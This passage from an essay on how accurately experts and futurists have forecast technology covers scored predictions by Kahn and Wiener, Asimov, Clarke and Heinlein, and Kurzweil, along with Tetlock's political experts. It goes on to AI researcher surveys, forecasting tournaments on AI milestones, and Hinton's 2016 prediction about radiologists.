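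The same difficulty weakens Wise's finding about expertise. Specialists may have known more than laymen but failed more often because their predictions were more detailed. Wise also counted predictions only as right or wrong, so experts got no credit for being less sure of the ones that failed. But his is the most direct comparison available for Kelvin's period, and it does not support the idea, mildly suggested by Kelvin's own record, that people forecast better close to their own work. J. Scott Armstrong, who studied forecasting methods, reached a similar conclusion in 1980 after reviewing research in several other fields. He thought that a forecaster needs a low minimum of knowledge, and that expertise beyond it adds little accuracy.

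### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) checked all of them in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. A rating of 3 meant "Not Yet", so a forecast of something possible but late counted as a failure. About 45 per cent of the forecasts met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct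 to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, but in each of the other fields, fewer than about half were. Albright's explanation is that computing equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend those trends. Gordon Moore, research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, had extended such a trend in 1965, when he forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year and reach about 65,000 by 1975. The most complex chips of 1975 came close to that number.

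Albright devised his explanation after seeing the result, and people remember Moore because he was right. However, Turing's forecast independently supports Albright's explanation. Turing was right about memory, which improved steadily, but wrong about programming, where he had no trend to extend.

Kahn and Wiener were much better at picking innovations to forecast than at judging how likely they were. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, that they thought each innovation had a good chance, but rejects it because they go on to list 25 "less likely" innovations and describe them as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If those were the less likely innovations, Kahn and Wiener must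 have given each of the first hundred a probability above 83 per cent.

Had they given 90 per cent to every item on a list of which 45 per cent came true, their average Brier score would be

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.0045 + 0.4455 = 0.45

Somebody who knew nothing and gave every item a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener plainly knew something, since a list that includes "pervasive business use of computers" is better than a random one, but they scored worse than 0.25 because they were too confident.

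Muehlhauser admits some doubts about this verdict. Kahn and Wiener deny elsewhere in the book that they are trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and many items are ambiguous. Nobody polled specialists in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, so the study can't show whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than specialists would have.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested whether nine features of forecasts affected their accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones, and forecasts of the near future were more accurate than those of the distant future. Both results fit Albright's explanation, since trends are quantitative and are more likely to last five years than thirty.

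### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people who had thought carefully about future technology but had not become famous for being right. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase, and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He reports the result in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

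The consultancy Arb Research did the scoring for Karnofsky. It gathered 475 files, about a third of everything the three men had written outside fiction, and extracted every prediction about technology it could find. Its scorers marked each prediction right, wrong, or ambiguous, a category that included near misses. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested. The table covers predictions at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky left the ambiguous ones out of his percentages, and the last column gives the percentages with those counted as wrong.

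| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, without the ambiguous | Right, with the ambiguous as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein differ more on the predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty. Leaving out the ambiguous ones, Clarke was right in 14 of 24, Asimov in 10 of 21 and Heinlein in 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on a telephone screen. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

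Karnofsky considers this record respectable for casual guesses. Leech (2022), in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, is slightly less positive, saying that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Asimov had taught biochemistry, Clarke had a degree in physics and mathematics, and Heinlein had trained as a naval officer, so their results are best read as a rough guide to what educated generalists, rather than ordinary laymen, can do. They gave almost no probabilities. Most of their predictions also had no clear date, and Arb usually assigned these the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

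The scores also depend on how generously one reads the predictions. Clarke predicted in 1986 that AI in 2019 would "be flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities", which Arb's scorers marked as ambiguous in their published data. They marked him right for saying that people should start worrying about giving military robots a higher level of values, but noted that the remark was "almost too vague to mean anything".

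In the comments under Karnofsky's article, a reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein right for predicting that a single electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb's data collector agreed to change the verdict to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the prediction was clearly wrong. They also disagreed about Heinlein's claim in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The reader thought this was obviously right, since Sputnik launched eight years later. The collector pointed out that Heinlein was describing an elderly aunt who retires to the Moon, so he must have meant travel for ordinary people. Another reader questioned the choice of writers. Authors whose forecasts soon look silly may never become classics, so even the "Big Three" may be partly selected for being right.

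Other people who have scored the same material disagree just as much. In 1997, Justin Rye reviewed Heinlein's predictions for the year 2000 and thought them laughably inaccurate. The novelist John C. Wright reviewed them in *Robert Heinlein’ famous predictions* and judged them, on the whole, "both bold and accurate". Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had a language model extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. The model and Arb's scorers gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that both had found. Ten is a small sample, but disagreement on three predictions in ten would be enough to move a writer from mediocre to good.

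### Luu's harsher count

The programmer Dan Luu published a much less favourable review in September 2022. *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Linch, 2022) sums up its verdict on futurists' record as "overall quite bad". Luu also chose the futurists by a rule, taking the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most of them had written too vaguely, or about too distant a future, for Luu to score. The business writer Patrick Dixon was right 10 per cent of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent (four predictions out of 59), and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent in the part of his book that Luu read.

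Luu's main objections to the scoring of the science-fiction writers were that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb had marked as right some statements that could not have been wrong, such as that something "may well" happen. The three writers' scores are lower in the last column of the table, which addresses the first objection, but they are still far above Dixon's, and Luu accepts that the writers did better than the futurists on the Wikipedia list. The second objection is harder to answer without rescoring everything.

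Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on the standard used to score him. An associate of his claims that 86 per cent of his predictions were right, while Luu puts the figure at 7 per cent. Volunteers who scored the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false, according to Karnofsky. Among his predictions from the same year for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. These assessments cover partly different lists of predictions, but that can't by itself explain a range from 7 to 86 per cent.

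Luu also reviewed several people who had forecast well, including the programmer Steve Yegge and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s, and concluded that good forecasters know their subject in detail and study their own mistakes. This contradicts Wise, who found that specific expertise made no difference. But Luu picked these people from memory because they had been right, and admits this may bias the comparison. Equally knowledgeable people who were wrong would not have come to mind.

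Karnofsky mentions two further studies with overall accuracy rates of 76 and 37 per cent. One of them, Kott and Perconti's *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), examines forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. These percentages mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were and how strictly they were judged. Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the same judges applied the same standard to both sides. This gives more weight to the findings that computing was more predictable than other fields in 1967, that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and that Wise's experts did no better than his laymen.

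### Clarke's first law

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke proposed a law that when a "distinguished but elderly scientist" calls something possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he calls it impossible, he is very probably wrong. Newcomb was one of his chief examples. The table applies the second half of the law to the best-known older scientists who doubted flight, atomic energy or thinking machines.

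| Scientist | Age | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeConte, 1888 | 65 | Powered flight by people is physically impossible | Wrong |
| Kelvin, 1896 | 72 | No faith in flight except by balloon | Wrong |
| Newcomb, 1906 | 71 | No known means can make long flights practical | Wrong |
| Millikan, about 1930 | About 60 | Nature rules out useful atomic energy | Wrong |
| Rutherford, 1933 | 62 | Present methods will not yield useful atomic energy | Right about those methods |
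| Penrose, 1989 | About 58 | No computer can simulate human understanding | Unresolved |

Four of the five resolved claims were wrong, as Clarke's law suggests, but the list suffers from selection bias. Scientists have correctly called many other things impossible, and people rarely collect those remarks. In 1775, for example, the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built a working one since.

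The first half of the law is hard to refute for a different reason. One success is enough to prove that something is possible, and if the prediction had no date, any number of failures leaves the question open. The same success would refute anyone who had called the thing impossible, a claim that only a proof from physics or mathematics can confirm. Over time, then, optimists can be proved right and sceptics wrong, but the reverse hardly ever happens. Simon was right that a computer could do what he predicted in chess but wrong by almost thirty years about when, and under Clarke's law his prediction would count only as a success.

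In 1977 Asimov proposed an amendment to Clarke's first law: if the lay public fervently supports an idea that distinguished elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right. The amendment excludes perpetual motion and most quack medicine. It also shows that the original law worked only for ideas that already had some serious support, such as the aeroplane in the 1890s.

### Does age make scientists resist new ideas?

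Clarke was joking when he defined "elderly" in physics as over thirty, since by that standard Fermi was elderly when he estimated a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction. But many people believe that older scientists resist new ideas. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether older scientists are slower to accept new theories in *Planck's Principle* (1978). They checked which of 67 British scientists active in 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, had accepted evolution by 1869. Older men were somewhat less likely to have accepted it, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation, so it was a poor guide to how any particular scientist would respond. The study covers one theory in one country,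 so it can't rule out a larger effect elsewhere.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), a larger study by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, examined 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. After such a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more, and their papers were unusually likely to become influential. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a field's leader. Perry's embarrassment about doubting Kelvin is an example of this reluctance. The stars may have been open to argument, so the study is evidence of their power rather than their stubbornness. It does not measure whether they were worse at forecasting.

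Neither study therefore gives a reason to mark down a forecast because the forecaster is old. Kelvin backed Marconi at seventy-seven.

### Tetlock's political experts

The largest test of expert forecasters concerns politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's economic growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts gave each answer a probability, which left Tetlock with about 82,000 probabilities to score. Because he chose the questions and counted all the answers, his results avoid the selection bias of books that collect only failed predictions.

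On average, the experts' forecasts were about as accurate as giving all three answers the same probability, and less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were no more accurate about their own region or subject than experts from other fields who followed the news, though both groups beat undergraduates who had read only short summaries. That resembles Armstrong's low minimum, in that a forecaster needs some knowledge, but a well-informed newspaper reader may already have enough.

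A person can know quite a lot and still score this badly. Suppose an expert always gives one answer 80 per cent and the other two 10 per cent each. His Brier score, averaged over the three answers, is 0.02 when he is right and 0.49 when he is wrong. If he is right half the time, much more often than the one time in three expected from guessing, he averages about 0.25. Somebody who gives every answer one third scores 0.22, which is better. If the expert instead gave his favourite answer 50 per cent and the others 25 each, he would score 0.21, beating the equal guesses without knowing anything more.

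Events that the experts called impossible or nearly so happened about 15 per cent of the time, and events they called certain or nearly so failed to happen about a quarter of the time. Experts who said "impossible" were far too sure of themselves, but they were right about 85 per cent of the time, so Clarke's "very probably wrong" does not describe them.

Tetlock also found that experts whom the media often consulted were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. The most likely explanation is that editors want a clear, bold story, and the people who supply one tend to interpret everything through a single big idea. Tetlock called such people hedgehogs, after a saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. The foxes, who drew on many ideas and often qualified their claims, forecast better. Fame as a commentator is therefore a reason to trust an expert's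 forecasts slightly less. But Kelvin and Rutherford were famous for discoveries, and Tetlock did not test whether eminence in research has the same effect.

Tetlock's results apply only partly to technology. An election or a coup depends on what rivals expect each other to do, but whether a chip works does not, and Moore had a steady trend to extend. Engineers can also help make their own forecasts come true, as Kelvin did at Niagara. But questions such as when aircraft will carry passengers, or whether industry will take all the water from a waterfall, depend on money, law and public opinion as well as physics. Tetlock's pessimism is most likely to apply to these questions, and Wise found that people predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves.

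### When experience makes judgment reliable

Some experts have excellent judgment, and two psychologists who disagreed about experts tried to work out which. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to collapse and got their crews out in time. Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of confident professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold:

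1. The environment is regular enough for some signs to be reliably connected with what happens next.
2. The expert has had long practice in it, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Chess players and fire commanders meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or predict distant political events do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence does not show whether the conditions hold, because people feel sure whenever a story is coherent. The same person may be skilled at one task and have no skill at a neighbouring one, without clearly knowing where their skill ends.

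A scientist can be excellent at research but poor at forecasting partly because forecasters get slower and less frequent feedback. An experimenter learns within days or months whether an idea works. Someone who starts making twenty-year forecasts at thirty will have seen the results of at most two rounds by seventy, and circumstances will have changed in between. Newcomb got prompt corrections when he predicted the positions of the planets, but he had no comparable practice in predicting inventions. Fermi had made hundreds of measurements of how neutrons behave in paraffin or water, but in January 1939 nobody had practice in judging whether fission, which had just been discovered, would release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

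Moore was unusually well placed to make forecasts. The trend was regular, and new generations of chips came often enough for him to keep checking whether the doubling had continued. People who forecast quantities like this can learn from their errors. Someone forecasting a one-time event, such as the first powered flight, can't learn this way and has to rely on argument or on the base rate for similar cases.

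*On Futurism*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests addressing the shortage of feedback by having people record twenty-year forecasts throughout their careers. Others could then listen to eighty-year-olds with a good record over three rounds. The post predicts that almost nobody would, because people would dismiss these forecasters as lucky and out of touch with the latest developments unless they also had status from some other source. Three rounds would also be weak evidence unless each included a good number of separate forecasts.

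### Trespassers and outsiders

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for people competent in one field passing judgment on questions in another where they lack the evidence or skills. One example in his 2019 article of that name is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment. Two controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic, published in 1979 and 1985, found that patients who took vitamin C by mouth did no better than those who took a placebo. Pauling was distinguished and elderly when he said the treatment worked, so his case also counts against the first half of Clarke's law.

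Ballantyne argues that knowledge in one field gives people confidence in another without helping them notice what they are missing there. Newcomb is a good example. His arithmetic was professional, but he did not know what glider pilots had already learned about landing, and he would not have learned from astronomy that he needed to ask.

The diagnosis is harder to apply when a question belongs to several fields, as Ballantyne recognises many important questions do. In 1903, whether an aeroplane could carry passengers depended on mechanics, engine building, materials and the skill of pilots. Nobody was an expert in all of them, so everybody who answered was trespassing to some extent. People can still reasonably answer such questions, but they should be less confident and find out what people in the other fields know.

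Experts can also misjudge claims in their own field. Pauling, who accepted a false claim in a field he did not know, was a leading expert on the structure of crystals. Yet for years he rejected Dan Shechtman's discovery, published in 1984, of crystals whose pattern never exactly repeats. Pauling argued in print that they were ordinary crystals grown together. Shechtman won the 2011 Nobel Prize for the discovery.

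Outsiders sometimes see what a field has missed. Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents move, was a meteorologist, and most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. Dreyfus, a philosopher, saw the weakness of programs built on explicit rules before most of the people who wrote them. But such examples, like those in a book of experts' blunders, are a biased sample, because people tend to forget the many outsiders who were wrong.

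In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve and had opened to more than 12,000 scientists. People were more likely to submit a winning solution if the problem was further from their own field. These outsiders seem to have brought methods that the companies' specialists had not tried.

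The companies, however, could test every solution and pay only for one that worked, so wrong answers cost them almost nothing. Someone who hears a forecast has to decide whether to believe it before the result is known. An outsider's idea is worth hearing when somebody can check it, as Perry checked Kelvin's assumption about the Earth with a calculation that anyone could repeat. Being an outsider is no longer an advantage when the idea can't be checked for twenty years, and Wise's results suggest that being an expert may not be much of an advantage then either.

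## How well have experts forecast AI since 2016?

Since 2016, several organisations have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters for dates and probabilities for advances in AI, and enough time has passed to score some of their answers. Like Tetlock's study of political experts, these surveys and tournaments avoid most of the selection bias in collections of famous remarks.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

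AI Impacts, the project led by Katja Grace, has emailed four surveys to people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports between 352 and 2,778 respondents per survey. Respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and add: "Think feasibility, not adoption." Another question is about when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

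| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of automating all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The latest results came out in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The forecast therefore moved from 2047 to 2042 within about fourteen months, and the change can't reflect anything researchers learned from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

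The mix of respondents may also have affected the forecast dates. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, but from six conferences and journals in 2024. It sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies, 1,580 of them usable. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places AI Impacts searched.

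The two columns of dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for every task. It was 56 years later in the 2024 survey and 105 years later in the 2022 survey. The survey paper says the reason for such a large gap is unknown. One possible reason is that respondents consider several particular occupations before the question about all occupations, which may remind them of difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task". A writer who quotes only 2042 is reporting the earlier of two answers from the same group of researchers.

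Smaller changes of wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two versions of the timing questions. Some respondents name the year in which an event becomes 50 per cent likely, while others give its probability by a fixed year. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives an example from 2016 about classifying images. Respondents who named a year expected a 50 per cent chance by 2020, while those who gave a probability didn't expect that chance until 2026.

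The survey's combined forecast can be 2042 even if no respondent believes in that date. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, combine the curves, and find the year in which the combined curve reaches 50 per cent. Fitting and combining the curves both require judgment. If half the respondents were sure of 2030 and the other half of 2100, the average curve would stay at 50 per cent for seventy years, and a small change of method could move the date by decades. Real answers are less divided, but they are spread widely enough that a shift of five years is modest.

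### Milestones that came early and late

None of the dates forecast for human-level machines has arrived, but Grace also asked experts about smaller achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. In 2023 Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, graded the forecasts for 32 of these.

The 2016 respondents did well. Alexander counts six milestones that came earlier than their median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. If the dates in his table are read strictly, eight were late, which still shows no strong bias. The median forecast for writing a high-school history essay was 2023, and Alexander judged that AI reached that standard in 2023. Only one result fell outside the respondents' 90 per cent range. They had been confident that a program would have beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, and none had.

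In the summer of 2022 Grace asked a mostly new group the same questions, and their forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The lack of late milestones means little, because every median date was 2024 or later, so none could have been overdue in 2023. The early arrivals are better evidence, because respondents had given eight of them less than a 10 per cent chance of coming so soon. If the group had been well calibrated, that should have happened to at most about three of the 32 milestones.

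Some of the nine had happened before the survey began. A poker program called Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents didn't expect a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. They may have read the question as harder than it was because they assumed nobody would ask about something already achieved. That explanation doesn't apply to the five milestones that Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT had met, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey. The median forecasts for those five were between four and ten years.

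Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task sounded, and a moderately hard task sounds five or ten years away whenever someone asks. The median forecast moved by three years between 2016 and 2022. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to their earlier dates, and it would have moved by six years if they had always named the same number of years ahead. On this account, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because language models happened to arrive at the end of its usual five to ten years.

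Mathematics is an exception, since respondents' median forecast for when a machine could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal moved from 2066 in 2016 to 2037 in 2022. AI systems had proved new results in research mathematics by 2026, so even the 2022 forecast was probably about ten years too late.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 respondents gave at least a 50 per cent chance that an AI system could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and at least a 50 per cent chance that one could fine-tune a language model without help by then. They also gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

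### The mathematics olympiad

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The 169 participants were specialists in those threats or superforecasters (people from any field with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by the middle of 2025.

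One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to this result and to three others, on MATH (a set of competition maths problems), MMLU (a large multiple-choice test in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts).

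| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the olympiad question, the domain experts' forecast has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. As with Fermi, one bad score proves little, but both groups gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance.

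The domain experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about all four results. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same progress in language models produced all four, so they were far from independent and the true ratio is much smaller.

The AI specialists also may not have understood technology better than the superforecasters did. Climate specialists were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about technology in their field, but this made them less accurate. They expected facilities to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups of specialists may simply have expected more of their own field, which made forecasts more accurate only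 for AI.

Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. They easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend. Accuracy on the short-term questions was also unrelated to people's views on the long-term risks, so it doesn't show which group is right about those risks.

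### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute now also runs a standing panel of more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Few of the panel's forecasts can be checked yet, but an early comparison again suggests that experts expected too little progress. The panel's median forecast for the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made up of programming contest problems, was 14 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score was on problems from the third quarter of 2025, while the forecast was for a later set, which might be harder. The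 institute still takes the result as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the dates the panel gave for artificial general intelligence between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To qualify, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but these dates assume that such a system arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Someone who held those two expert opinions would give only a 40 per cent chance of arrival by 2050 (half of 80), and would reach 50 per cent some years later.

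The 80 per cent was an estimate of whether most panel members would agree that such a system existed. The institute uses such questions because nobody can measure "general intelligence" directly, but they are easy to misreport. When it launched the panel, the institute presented one result as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, then corrected the wording after a reader objected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now explains that the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert could think rapid progress very unlikely and still expect about a quarter of the panel to say that it had happened.

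Other forecasters expect general AI much sooner. In July 2026, the median forecast was October 2032 for the harder question about general AI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and build a track record. The question's criteria include expert-level answers in any subject, but they are easier to meet than the panel's definition. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, in 2027 after all.

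His alarm followed a report of 5 November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that development there, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Even if it is correct, Kokotajlo's date could still be wrong, and nobody can yet score the forecasts of 2027, 2032 or 2050.

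### What the Metaculus tournament measured

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament with prizes and 111 questions about AI. Sixty-nine of the questions had clear answers by June 2023, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked whether the forecasts leaned towards optimism or pessimism.

Forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of possible values for each question. If their forecasts are unbiased, the true value should fall in the top half of the distribution as often as in the bottom half, and in the lowest tenth one time in ten. Overall, the results showed no bias. When Prieto separated them by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated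 economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, but this could have been chance.

Prieto warns against reading too much into the contrast. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

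The forecasts as a whole were only slightly better than chance. Prieto used a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the possible range gets zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. The AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort.

In a separate comparison with similar results, Metaculus forecasts on yes-or-no questions beat a simple formula based on past frequency by a smaller margin for AI questions (0.88) than for questions in general (1.25). Alexander describes the AI margin as about half as big, but by these figures it is about 70 per cent as big.

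### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and Google, made the best-known overoptimistic forecast of this period. At a 2016 conference on machine learning and business in Toronto, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His reason was that a program could get far more experience than any doctor.

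Hinton was a leading specialist in the image-recognition side of this question. In 2012 he and two students had built a network that recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than its rivals, and he had helped develop the methods he was describing. But he had never practised medicine or run a hospital department, so he was not a specialist in what radiologists do all day or how hospitals adopt new equipment.

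Image-reading systems improved quickly. In November 2017 researchers at Stanford University reported that their network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. Other researchers soon found that networks trained to spot pneumonia at one hospital often did worse on images from another. A network can learn to recognise a particular scanner or group of patients, which helps only with images from the hospital where it was trained.

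By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, most of them for one task or a few. In Europe one product had approval to report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The best evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists usually read every mammogram, but in the trial an AI program first estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the others. This method detected 29 per cent more cancers than standard screening, with 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists. Hinton was right that AI could take over a large part of this work, but radiologists still read every image.

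Radiologists' employment did not fall. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses many AI systems, had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that the average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015.

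Mousa gives several reasons. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. One study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Regulators and insurers are slower to accept a program that works alone than one that assists a doctor. When reading becomes faster and cheaper, doctors may also order more scans. These reasons don't rule out AI reducing the number of radiologists, but forecasters had to consider them before concluding that AI would replace radiologists because it could read images.

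Hinton had softened his view by spring 2017, when he told the *New Yorker* that radiologists would move from perceptual work to more cognitive work. In 2025 he told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This fairly corrects his technical forecast, but not his advice to stop training radiologists, which would have been sound only if programs were also going to take over the rest of the job.

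The advice could also have done more harm than an ordinary wrong forecast. Becoming a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school, and more than 1,000 doctors start each year. If programmes had admitted nobody for five years, the country would have lost more than 5,000 future radiologists, equal to over a tenth of the number it has now, and could not have replaced them quickly.

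### Driverless cars by 2025

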